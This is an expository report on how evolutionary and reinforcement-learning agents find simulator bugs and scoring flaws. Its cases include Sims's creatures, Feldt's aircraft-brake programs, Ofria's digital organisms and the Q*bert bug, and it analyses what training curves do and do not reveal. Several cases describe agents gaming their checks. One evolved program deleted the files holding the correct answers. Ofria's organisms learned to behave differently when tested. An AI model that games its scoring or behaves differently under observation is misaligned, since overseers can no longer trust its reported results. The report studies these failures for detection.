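# Sudden discovery of simulator exploits in evolutionary and reinforcement-learning runs

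## What counts as an exploit and how a run is scored

A simulator exploit is a behaviour that raises an agent's score by using a flaw or unintended feature of the simulated world or its scoring system. An agent is any program that chooses actions, such as bending a simulated robot's joints or pressing a video game's buttons. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe an early case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, and some of them swam at impossible speeds by exploiting arithmetic errors in his physics program. Later cases involve Atari games, robot models, neural networks that imitate a game, and language models that write code. In some of them the score jumped, and the researchers learned why only when they watched the agent.

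Researchers train in simulators mainly because simulated physics often runs much faster than real time, which allows far more practice. But no simulator matches the world exactly, and a training process that tries millions of behaviours has a fair chance of finding the mismatches.

### How training improves a policy

An agent follows a policy, the rule that turns what it observes into its next action. The policy is usually a neural network, a function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. A rollout is one run of the policy through the environment from start to finish. Training changes the network's numbers so that later rollouts score better. Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning do this in different ways.

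An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate policies. It copies them with small random changes, runs each copy, scores it with a formula called the fitness function, and makes more copies of the high scorers in the next round, or generation. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. The algorithm makes more copies of the policies that travelled furthest, without checking how they covered the distance.

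A reinforcement-learning algorithm usually trains one policy. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The total reward from one rollout is its return, the counterpart of fitness. A policy can't learn from actions it never tries, so most of these algorithms make its choices partly random, and a random choice is one way for an agent to hit an unknown flaw. The algorithm then treats reward from a glitch the same as reward from good walking.

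In an evolutionary run, one lucky individual can become the ancestor of much of the next generation. Reinforcement learning typically updates the policy on a whole batch of rollouts at once, so one unusual rollout may have very little effect unless its return is enormous.

### What the performance curve shows

A performance curve plots return or fitness against training time, and its shape depends a good deal on which statistic the researcher plots. In the legged robot example, with made-up figures, a population of 100 controllers walks about 10 metres each, until one of them twitches a foot in a way that makes the simulator throw it 500 metres. A curve of the best score jumps from 10 to 500 in a single generation. A curve of the mean score rises from 10 to 14.9, which could pass for a modest improvement in walking. If half of the next generation inherits the twitch, the mean rises to about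 255, so the mean curve shows the jump one generation later than the best-score curve.

Reinforcement learning curves usually plot the mean return, often smoothed so that each point averages the last hundred rollouts or so. If a normal rollout returns 10 and an exploit returns about 500, an exploit that turns up once in 1,000 rollouts raises the mean only to about 10.5, a change that ordinary noise would hide. Researchers also tend to repeat a training run from several random starting points and plot the average of the runs. If five runs hit the same flaw at five different times, the averaged curve climbs in five smaller steps and may look like steady learning.

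A plateau, a stretch in which the curve stays nearly flat, shows only that whatever is happening is too rare or too small to move the plotted number. By contrast, one accidental record score permanently raises a curve of the best score so far, even if the behaviour never happens again.

A curve can make two separate events, discovery and takeover, look like one. Discovery is the first rollout in which an agent triggers the exploit. Takeover is the period in which the exploit goes from rare accident to usual behaviour. Between the two, the trigger rate, which is the share of rollouts in which the exploit occurs, rises. For the twitching robot it was 1 percent in one generation and about 50 percent in the next. Discovery may come long before takeover or at almost the same time, and whether anyone could have predicted the jump depends heavily on that gap.

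A warning sign is something measurable before takeover that would have let an observer predict the exploit. A video that explains a jump after the fact is a diagnosis. The trigger rate would be an excellent warning sign, but nobody can count triggers of an unknown bug without knowing what the exploit looks like. Observers can log cruder signals in advance, such as the highest return in each batch or any speed that the robot's motors couldn't produce.

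The other safeguard is an independent measure of success that the agent does not train on, such as its performance in a corrected simulator, a hidden test, or a person's review of the video. Dharna and colleagues include the researcher Jakob Foerster's recollection of agents learning to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II. The agents' rewards were rising, and the team took this for progress until somebody looked at what the agents were doing.

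### Errors in the program and gaps around it

An exploit can come from an error in the program that simulates the physics or runs the game. Physics programs are prone to such errors because they approximate continuous motion in small time steps, often a few thousandths or hundredths of a second long. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, moves an object in a straight line at its current velocity for the whole step. It then updates the velocity, treating the current forces as constant over the step.

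The error is tiny for slow, smooth movement, but for quick movement it is larger and can add energy that no force supplied. For example, a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring has constant total energy in reality, but Euler's method multiplies that energy by 1 + (ωh)² at each step, where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. If ωh is 0.1, the weight gains 1 percent per step and has about 2.7 times its starting energy after 100 steps. Because the term is squared, an oscillation ten times as fast has a hundred times the percentage gain per step. A training process that rewards speed will therefore favour rapid twitching if the simulator has this fault.

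Collisions are another source of simulator errors. An object falling at 10 metres per second moves 10 centimetres in a 0.01-second time step, so it can be above the floor at one step and well inside it at the next. The program then has to push it out, and a poorly calculated push also adds energy. Game programs can fail in ways unrelated to physics. Lehman and colleagues describe an Atari game that, after a particular sequence of moves, did not advance to the next level and kept awarding points.

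Exploits can also come from the way a simulator interacts with the training wrapper around it. Researchers usually connect a learning algorithm to a commercial game through a layer of software that passes observations to the agent, passes its actions back, computes the reward and decides when a rollout ends. The combination can be exploitable even when the game and the wrapper each work as intended. Foerster's StarCraft agents, for example, ran out of the area in which the wrapper gave them control, and the game's built-in opponent program then took over their units and fought competently for them.

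### Badly chosen rewards, and why the line is blurred

The remaining source of exploits is a reward that measures the wrong thing. The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they trained on the game's score, assuming the score would reflect how well it raced. The game did not malfunction, but it gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

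This report covers errors in the simulator's code and gaps in the wrapper around it, and discusses faulty rewards only where a case also involves one of these. The division is convenient, but Dharna and colleagues, who sort exploits into flawed rewards and weak environments, call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the limits of the environment jointly define the task. They classify an exploit by its remedy, blaming the reward if the designers have to change what they reward and the environment if they have to repair the simulated world.

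Classifying an exploit by its fix reflects the engineers' convenience more than the agent's behaviour, because designers can often choose between fixes. The StarCraft team closed the loophole by changing how the environment handled its boundary, so Dharna and colleagues file the case under environments. They add that if the team had instead penalised agents for handing over control, the same behaviour would have counted as reward hacking. In another of their cases, agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulator ran away forever across an endless floor. OpenAI's researchers put up walls and also added a penalty for leaving the play area, so the case could have gone under either heading.

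In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) go further and treat simulator bugs as one class of specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without the intended outcome. They count the choice of training environment as part of a task's specification, so a bug and a bad reward are both mistakes in it. They trace the bug cases to false assumptions about the simulator, most likely about details that "simply never occurred to the designer". It's hard to disagree with them about the causes. Even the CoastRunners exploit depended on the environment as much as on the reward. Dharna and colleagues point out that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon.

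Still, a rough test for separating simulator errors from reward flaws in most cases is whether the simulator's programmer would call the event a bug if no agent were being scored. Reappearing targets are part of the game, whereas a creature that gains energy from nowhere exposes an error whatever the reward is. The wrapper cases are harder to classify, since each piece of software may be working as intended. The distinction also matters for detection, because someone can look for physics errors without knowing the agent's goal, for instance by checking whether energy is conserved, but can identify a reward flaw only by judging what the task was for.

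### Where the accounts come from

Much of the evidence comes from two collections. Lehman and colleagues compiled one by sending a call to the mailing lists of researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers; a journal version followed in 2020. They made the contributors co-authors, so most accounts are first-hand. The most relevant anecdotes appear under the heading "unintended debugging", where evolution exposed faults in software or hardware. Others concern badly chosen fitness functions, solutions that were simply better than expected, and similarities to biology.

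Dharna and colleagues published their sequel in August 2026, with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. They count 16 as newly documented and took the other 10 from the public record, such as interviews and published papers. Here too, only some of the anecdotes are relevant. Several celebrate legitimate successes, such as Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. Six are listed under weaknesses of the environment, though a few of those listed under language models belong there as well.

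Both collections describe what the agent did much better than how its score changed during the run. The illustrations in the 2018 collection show creatures, robots, game screens and evolved pictures, and the two figures in *AI Finds A Way* show program code. Both mention score changes mostly in passing. Lehman and colleagues report that in an experiment in automatic program repair, perfect scores appeared "suddenly and strangely" after several generations; one of the evolved programs had deleted the files that held the correct answers. This describes a sudden jump, but not how long the plateau before it lasted or how many other runs never jumped.

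This is partly because of how Dharna and colleagues gathered the stories. They asked for a quick summary of any time an AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", but did not ask for training logs. They also gave a sample anecdote as a guide to length, detail and surprise.

It also means that surprising cases had the best chance of getting in. Lehman and colleagues explain that such episodes usually go unpublished because surprise seems too subjective for a scientific paper, the glitch usually has nothing to do with the research question, and journals expect the final, successful experiment. Their collection includes some of these episodes, but it is selective too. An exploit that added 5 percent to a score over a long stretch of training would look like learning, so probably nobody would notice it or submit it. This filter must contribute to the impression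 that exploits arrive as sudden jumps, though we don't know by how much. The collections also can't show how common exploits are, because they don't count the runs in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of practitioners as future work.

The two collections are also not independent, because they share authors. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune led the 2018 collection and co-authored the sequel. Victoria Krakovna, who with her colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, also co-authored the sequel.

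Later summaries also get details wrong, even when careful people write them. Dharna and colleagues group CoastRunners with the Atari games, but Clark and Amodei ran it through Universe, OpenAI's software for training and measuring agents. Krakovna and colleagues describe the game's targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add to guide learning, but by OpenAI's account the targets were the game's ordinary way of scoring. Neither error changes the lesson about rewards. But the state of a score just before a jump is a finer detail, and the original papers and logs, where they exist, are better sources for it than any later summary.

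## Evolved creatures and controllers that used numerical errors

Karl Sims evolved his creatures on a Connection Machine CM-5, a supercomputer that could test many of them at once. Each creature consisted of rigid blocks with flexible joints, and a small network of simulated neurons applied forces at those joints. Body and network evolved together, so Sims never specified what a creature should look like or how it should move. His four-minute film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) shows successful creatures swimming, walking, jumping and competing for a green cube. The film's web page also offers a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures had found unexpected ways to cheat.

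A typical run had 300 creatures and lasted 50 to 100 generations. Sims scored swimmers by turning gravity off, adding a water-like resistance and measuring how fast each creature's centre of mass travelled during a test of perhaps ten seconds. Speed late in the test counted for more, so a creature couldn't win with one push at the start. The best fifth of each generation survived, and their offspring replaced the rest.

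### Momentum and energy from nowhere

Some exploits relied on correctly simulated physics. Sims scored land creatures on their average speed over the ground, and Lehman and colleagues report that his first runs produced tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. A falling tower does move fast, so the fault was in the fitness function. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he began to measure.

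Other creatures depended on errors in the physics program. Some grew limbs like paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them. This can't work in reality because the body pushes back on the paddle equally hard, so the centre of mass stays where it was. It worked in Sims's program because of a bug in how the program conserved momentum. As a hypothetical example, if a faulty collision pushes the body forward with 1 unit of momentum and the paddle back with only 0.95, each blow adds 0.05 units of net momentum, and 200 blows add 10.

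Lehman and colleagues describe jumpers that also exploited a collision bug. If a creature brought the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it unrealistically high into the air. This may be the same bug that the paddlers used, but the surviving descriptions are too brief to tell.

No fitness curve survives from any of these runs. Sims published pictures and film of his creatures, but nobody recorded how long a population had swum or jumped before the first exploit appeared. An exploit could spread quickly under his selection rule. Of 300 creatures, 60 survived, and each had offspring in proportion to its fitness. If one survivor scored ten times as high as each of the other 59, it would produce about 35 of the 240 offspring. If all its offspring inherited the exploit, 36 creatures would have it in the next generation and about 261 in the one after that.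 Mutation and mating would break some copies and slow the spread, but the exploit could still take over within a handful of generations in a run of 50 or more.

### Why Euler's method rewards twitching

According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method to calculate motion, and some creatures evolved to swim impossibly fast by twitching small body parts so quickly that the method's errors pushed them through the water.

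Euler's method multiplies the energy of a weight on a frictionless spring by 1 + (ωh)² at each step, where ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and h the time step. The factor follows from the method's two updates, with x for the weight's position and v for its velocity:

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The weight's energy is proportional to ω²x² + v². Substituting the new values of x and v gives two xv terms that cancel, leaving the old energy times 1 + (ωh)². Amplitude, the farthest the weight swings from its resting point, is proportional to the square root of energy, so each step multiplies it by √(1 + (ωh)²). In a correct simulation, the amplitude would stay constant.

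At 0.01 seconds per step, 1,000 steps cover ten seconds, the lifetime of Sims's land creatures. The error over that time depends strongly on how fast the weight oscillates.

| Time for one oscillation | ωh | Amplitude after 1,000 steps | Energy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 seconds | 0.01 | 1.05 times the start | 1.1 times the start |
| 2.1 seconds | 0.03 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.63 seconds | 0.1 | 145 times | about 21,000 times |

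The growth factor doesn't depend on the size of the movement, so a tiny oscillation grows by the same percentage as a large one. Small parts are also easier to shake quickly. In Sims's world, as in nature, a joint's strength grew with the cross-section of the parts, and their mass grew with their volume. Halving a block's length, width and height cuts its mass to an eighth and its joint's strength to a quarter, so the joint can accelerate it about twice as hard.

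The spring is only a model of the fault, since the creatures had muscles and lost energy to the water. Euler's method can also miscalculate water resistance. If resistance is proportional to speed, each step multiplies a part's velocity by 1 − c, where c is larger for longer steps and lighter parts. At c = 0.1 the part slows by 10 percent, as it should. At c = 2.5 it ends the step moving backwards at one and a half times its former speed, so the water has accelerated it. Small parts would reach this range first because they have a lot of surface for their mass. It is unknown whether Sims's swimmers used this error, the spring-like one or both.

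A shorter time step weakens such an exploit without removing it. For the fast weight in the table, a step of 0.001 seconds cuts the ten-second growth in amplitude from a factor of 145 to about 1.6, but takes ten times as much computation. At that step, the amplitude of a weight that oscillates a little over three times as fast would still grow by a factor of 145. Sims switched to a more accurate method that estimated its own error and adjusted the step accordingly, and his program also shortened the step if two parts overlapped too far. In 1994 he warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error.

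### Soft robots that lengthened their own time step

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells. Lehman and colleagues explain that, to save computation, the simulator estimated the longest time step it could safely use for each robot, and it used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. The population evolved towards bodies of only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the corrective pushes gave the robots extra energy, so they vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

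The free energy can rise steeply as the time step gets longer. If the simulated ground behaves like a stiff spring, the energy stored in it grows with the square of the depth a cell reaches before the simulator detects the contact. That depth is roughly proportional to the time step, so doubling the step could give up to four times the energy.

Cheney's robots may also have evolved toward the exploit gradually. Losing one cell would give a robot a slightly longer time step and perhaps slightly more speed, so selection could have shrunk bodies a little at a time, with no jump in fitness. This is a guess from the mechanism, because the collection includes only pictures of the vibrating robots. Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, set a minimum body size and changed the formula for the time step.

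Evolution finds some bugs so reliably that chance can't have mattered much. In NERO, a video game released in 2005, characters evolved during play, and players put up walls to teach them to steer around obstacles. During development, the characters consistently evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the commercial software the game was built on.

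### Feldt's aircraft brakes

Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, encountered a numerical error unrelated to time steps. He was using genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, to produce software that stops aircraft on a runway. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the task. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable connected to two brake drums, and the software sets a new pressure on the drums for every 10 metres of cable. The software had to stop aircraft weighing 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms and arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second. It had to do so within 335 metres, without subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 times the force of gravity or exceeding limits on the force in the cable and on the aircraft's hook.

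A simulator ran each program on 25 landings and added up penalties, and a perfect program scored zero (Feldt, 1999, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*). An aircraft that ran past the 335-metre mark received 80 percent of the maximum overrun penalty, plus up to 20 percent more depending on how fast it was still travelling. The speed-based part let the algorithm distinguish a program that had nearly stopped the aircraft from one that had done nothing, so programs could improve gradually. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations.

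Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect programs for landing aircraft appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002) adds that every program in the population soon used the exploit, and that Feldt spotted the fault easily once he traced one of them through a simulated landing.

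The two accounts disagree about the fault. In the 2018 collection, which Feldt co-authored, the programs created a force too large for the computer to store, so its value rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot, which earned a perfect score. In Feldt's 2002 account, the programs returned "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The simulator mishandled this value and registered a successful stop that had used no energy.

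The 2002 version is more believable. Feldt wrote it about five years after the event rather than twenty, and it fits the task better. An aircraft with no force on it doesn't stop, so a force that stayed at zero should have drawn the overrun penalty. Feldt's programs also used floating-point numbers, and in standard floating-point arithmetic a result that is too large becomes infinity. "Not a number" would explain a perfect score, because any comparison with it, such as whether the force exceeds the limit, comes out false. A scoring program that adds a penalty only when the comparison is true would therefore add nothing. This is a reconstruction, since neither account gives the faulty line of code. Both accounts could be partly right, because subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number".

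Neither account includes a fitness curve, but both imply that the exploit appeared and took over near the start, with almost no plateau. Feldt's later results show how implausible such early success was. After repairing the fault and checking the simulator for others, he ran the algorithm 80 times, with 1,000 programs over 200 generations in each run, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. On average these programs failed about 1,300 landings, and the best failed 392. The comparison is a little unfair, since a perfect score during evolution covered only 25 landings. Still, the 80 full runs did not solve a problem that the faulty runs had apparently solved in a few generations.

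The suspicious speed alerted Feldt to the exploit but could not have warned him in advance, because the scores became suspicious only when programs were already using the fault. More test landings would probably not have caught it, since they would have run in the same simulator. In 1998, Feldt called the evaluation environment "a single point of failure" because it judges every program that evolves.

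Fixing one fault may leave others. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy formula allowed. They patched the formula, but the next results broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### Curves that looked wrong and a curve that looked right

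Feldt's scores improved faster than he expected, but an unexpectedly slow run can be just as informative. Lehman and colleagues describe how David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target. When they switched to a new version of the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that a bug had completely disabled its main motor. The networks had worked around the bug more than exploited it. They moved the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

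Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to keep their replication rates from rising so that he could study something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received them. Ofria randomised the inputs, but rates kept rising because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally compared each organism's rate with that of its ancestors while the experiment ran, and eliminated any that would have been faster.

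Ofria's flat stretch is the closest to a documented plateau in these early cases, but he imposed it himself. This made the later rise easy to notice, because his experiment should not have produced any rise.

*EC surprising us again* (2026), a post by a researcher at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, describes a student's project on soft robots that used evolutionary computation (EC). The student planned to use an island model, in which several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members, but first practiced with an ordinary genetic algorithm. On the student's graph, the fitness of the best robot in each generation started low, rose and settled at a higher value, as it does when a genetic algorithm is working well.

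The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. The robot was using a bug in the physics simulation to fly away.

A sudden discovery should show up clearly in a best-score curve. This curve looked ordinary, which suggests either that the robots found the bug early and then got better at using it, or that flying at first scored only slightly higher than moving properly. The post doesn't specify when the flying began, so we can't tell which happened. The curve's levelling-off isn't evidence that the robots were moving properly, because it shows only that the algorithm had stopped finding improvements, which can happen with a glitch as well as a gait.

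Prior suspicion, rather than anything in the numbers, prompted the check here. The post's author adds that robots are an easy case because anyone can see when one is flying, whereas the same thing could happen in optimisation problems with nothing to look at. Even for robots, a video of the final winner shows the flight only after the run is over. The student could have logged each robot's greatest height along with its fitness, which would have shown the generation in which flight began. But someone would have had to think of flight beforehand, and a height limit would not have caught Cheney's robots, which stayed near the ground.

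### Circuits that used their surroundings

Evolution can also exploit the quirks of physical hardware. Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. Lehman and colleagues report that a perfect circuit emerged after 5,000 generations, but it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled elements that had no connection to the main circuit, performance fell, apparently because the circuit was using subtle electromagnetic coupling with them. Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate solution, since the circuit did what Thompson asked. But because it would have failed in a warmer room, whether it solved his problem depends on where he meant to use it.

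In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on an attempt to evolve oscillators, which are circuits that generate a steadily repeating voltage on their own. Some high-scoring circuits instead worked as radio receivers, amplifying stray signals from nearby computers. The scoring procedure sampled each circuit's output for only 2 milliseconds, and the amplified signals were stable enough over that time to pass as an oscillation.

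The radio relied on real physics, and the weakness was in the measurement. Any drift or interruption that took longer than 2 milliseconds to appear could not lower the score. Turning off the neighbouring computers would have been an independent check, since a true oscillator doesn't need them. The usual account of the radio describes the finished circuits and leaves unclear whether their fitness jumped when one of them first picked up a signal or rose slowly as they became better amplifiers.

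## The Q*bert bug found by an evolution strategy

The Q\*bert bug is better documented than the evolved creatures and circuits, with a full description of the algorithm, scores from several runs and a training curve. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested on eight Atari games whether a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s could match a more elaborate one that Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2017. In Q\*bert, the simple method found a bug worth almost a million points.

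The player in Q\*bert steers an orange character around a pyramid of cubes. Each cube changes colour when he lands on it, and the game moves to the next stage once every cube has the target colour. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a game with five actions, four diagonal hops and standing still, and three lives. A purple enemy called Coily chases him. According to Arcade History's *Q\*bert* page, the Atari 2600 version awards 25 points for a cube and 500 for luring Coily off the edge of the pyramid. The pyramid has six rows, or 21 cubes, so colouring each cube once earns 525 points, 25 more than luring Coily off once.

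### Selection by rank

This kind of evolution strategy keeps a single neural network. In each generation, it tests many slightly altered copies, uses the results to adjust the original, and discards the copies. The Freiburg team's network received four recent frames of the game as small grey images and gave each joystick action a value, and the agent always took the action with the highest value. The network had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, together called θ.

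Each iteration starts with 798 mutants. The algorithm makes a mutant by adding random noise to every number in θ, which gives θ + σε, where ε is a fresh list of random numbers and σ sets the size of the changes. Each mutant plays one rollout of at most 25,000 steps. The algorithm then sorts the mutants by score, discards all but the best 50, and moves θ by a weighted average of their noise:

new θ = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

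Here ε₁ is the noise that produced the best mutant, ε₂ the noise that produced the runner-up, and so on. The weight for place i is

wᵢ = (log 50.5 − log i) / S

where S, the sum of the numerators for all 50 places, makes the weights add up to 1. With natural logarithms S is about 47.6, so first place gets 8.2 percent of the weight, second place 6.8 percent, tenth place 3.4 percent and fiftieth place 0.02 percent.

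This formula uses only the ranking of the scores. A mutant that scores a million points when the runner-up has 8,000 gets 8.2 percent of the weight, the same as if it had scored 8,025. If the weights were proportional to score and the other 49 parents had 8,000 points each, the million-point mutant would get 72 percent. Ranking therefore limits how much one extreme score can change the policy, but it also slows the spread of an exploit. The table shows how much of the update comes from mutants that trigger a bug, assuming they all outscore the rest.

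| Mutants that trigger the bug | Share of the 798 | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 51% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 76% |
| 50 | 6.3% | 100% |

Even these weights overstate how much the policy learns from a discovery. The next θ contains only 8 percent of the winning mutant's noise, mixed with noise from 49 others, and may not trigger the bug. In Sims's runs, a creature could pass a whole exploit to dozens of offspring. Most of each mutant's noise is also unrelated to the bug. Averaging many mutants tends to cancel this unrelated noise and leave the changes that successful mutants share. An exploit can take over once enough mutants trigger it in the same iteration for those shared changes to stand out.

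Luck also matters, because each mutant plays only once. Every rollout begins with a random wait of up to 30 empty actions, and little varies after that. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, note that the standard Atari research software is fully deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same state. The network's choices were deterministic too. The opening wait could therefore decide whether a given network triggered the bug.

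### The suicide trick and the blinking platforms

Chrabaszcz and his co-authors describe two odd strategies, both of which collect points without ever reaching the second level.

In the suicide trick, the agent gathers some points and then stops working on the pyramid. It waits until an enemy is next to it and jumps off the edge, the enemy follows, and the agent repeats the process. In their preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues explained this as a trade in which the agent gives up a life but earns enough points from the kill to win an extra one, which would be a legitimate way to play. In the version published in conference proceedings, they wrote instead that the game, for some unknown reason, doesn't count the jump as a lost life, and that the trick "turned out to be a known bug".

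Players had recorded a very similar bug. Atari Compendium, which catalogues oddities in Atari games, credits Tom Swingle with discovering that a player who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, loses no life. It lists the Freiburg agent's jump as a separate bug because the agent jumps off to the left. With this correction, the case is an example of an error in the game's program rather than a badly chosen reward.

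The other strategy uses the blinking-platform bug. The agent completes the first level and then hops around, apparently at random. The game does not advance, but the platforms blink and the score climbs to nearly a million by the time limit. That is an average of about 39 points per step over 25,000 steps, whereas an ordinary hop to a new cube scores 25 points once.

### What the scores reveal

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks per game with each method and played 30 rollouts with each network at each of two stages, which they call "1 hour" and "5 hours". These names assume an ideal set-up with 800 processors. The actual runs used 400 and took twice as long, except that the "1 hour" test came sooner if a run reached a billion frames first. The simple method's Q\*bert results are below, with the standard deviation of the 30 rollouts after the ± sign.

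| Place among the three runs | "1 hour" | "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Middle | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Lowest | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

The team sorted the runs by score, so the 8,000 and 263,242 in the top row need not come from the same run. The network that found the bug could have been the best, middle or worst of the three at the early test. At least one run got worse, because the lowest late score is below all three early ones. The team's reimplementation of the OpenAI method ended at 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300 and shows no sign of the bug. Three runs of each method give very little evidence about which is more likely to find it.

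The spread of 433,050 is larger than the mean. Scores can't fall below zero here, so a spread that large requires a few enormous results among many small ones. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report exactly this pattern, since the network that had learned the bug got a low score in 22 of its 30 rollouts. That is enough to work out roughly what the individual rollouts scored. Suppose that a fraction p = 8/30 of them scored a high value H and the rest a low value L. Then

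mean = pH + (1 − p)L = 263,242

spread = (H − L)√(p(1 − p)) = 433,050

The square root is about 0.442, so H − L is about 979,000. The first equation then gives L ≈ 2,100 and H ≈ 981,000, which fits the team's remark that the bug gave close to a million points. The count of eight also fits, because nine successes would make the low score negative. Seven would raise the low score to about 24,000, higher than any other Q\*bert network in the comparison scored, and would push the high score above a million.

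So probably no rollout scored close to 263,242. The low value of 2,100 is the less certain estimate, because any variation among the successful rollouts would raise it, perhaps by a few thousand points. If it is about right, the network had become worse at ordinary play. All three networks had scored at least 5,850 in every rollout at the early test, so whichever one learned the bug now scored lower in most of its games, and its median over the 30 rollouts would have fallen even though its average had risen at least 33-fold.

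The Q\*bert exploit produced a huge spread in scores, but legitimate strategies can do the same. In Breakout, one of the same team's networks scored 80 ± 143, an even larger spread relative to its mean. Its best strategy was the well-known one of digging a hole at the side of the wall and bouncing the ball through it, which worked from some starting conditions and failed from others. A spread of this kind indicates a strategy that succeeds only occasionally. The Q\*bert result stood out because the successful rollouts scored almost 60 times as much as the next-best network.

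A network whose scores barely vary could also be exploiting the bug. The middle result, 16,673.3 ± 6.2 before rounding, matches 28 rollouts of 16,675 points and two of 16,650. That network played almost the same game every time, as an agent in a reliable loop might. The paper doesn't identify which run learned the suicide trick. If it was this one, the agent lured Coily off at most 33 times per rollout, which seems few for a trick it could repeat indefinitely.

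### What the training curve could show

The published training curves are based on far fewer rollouts than the final scores. At each iteration, one processor played two rollouts with the current θ, and the team filtered out the noise to make the plots easier to read. They report that both methods often got stuck for extended periods in local optima, which are policies that no small change improves. They don't say how long the Q\*bert plateau lasted or when the jump happened. Judging by the final scores, the exploit took over sometime between the early and late tests, because none of the three early networks showed the bug in any rollout.

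A plateau would have been a poor warning sign, since plateaus occurred across the games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. Runs also commonly broke out of plateaus. The simple method improved significantly between the early and late tests in 16 of 24 comparisons, and the paper attributes only one score, of a million points, to a bug.

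Even after the network had learned the bug, two rollouts were too few to show it reliably. At the final trigger rate of 8 in 30, both rollouts miss the bug 54 percent of the time, one catches it 39 percent of the time, and both catch it 7 percent of the time, so the unfiltered curve would have jumped between roughly 2,000, 490,000 and 980,000 points. Smoothing would turn these jumps into a ramp or a step, depending on the filter, and neither would show when the network first triggered the bug. If the trigger rate was 1 percent earlier in the run, only about one iteration in 50 would contain a spike, which a noise filter could easily remove.

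The algorithm had far more information than the two plotted rollouts. If one rollout in a thousand triggered the bug, for both the mutants and θ, at least one of the 798 mutants would trigger it in 55 percent of iterations, but the plotted rollouts would show it in only 0.2 percent. The algorithm already sorted all 798 scores, so logging the top one would have taken almost no extra computation. A score near a million would have stood out in a game where everything else scored below 17,000. It is unclear from the published results how much advance warning such a log would have given, if any.

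### Where the bug comes from

Atari players at first suspected the emulator, the program that imitates the old console on a modern computer. In an AtariAge forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), one player said they had tried to move after completing the level and couldn't. Another pointed out that the research software contained an old version of the emulator. By late March 2018, a player who posts as gsampson35 had reproduced the glitch on a console by following the agent's moves, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving. The fault is therefore in the game, not the emulator.

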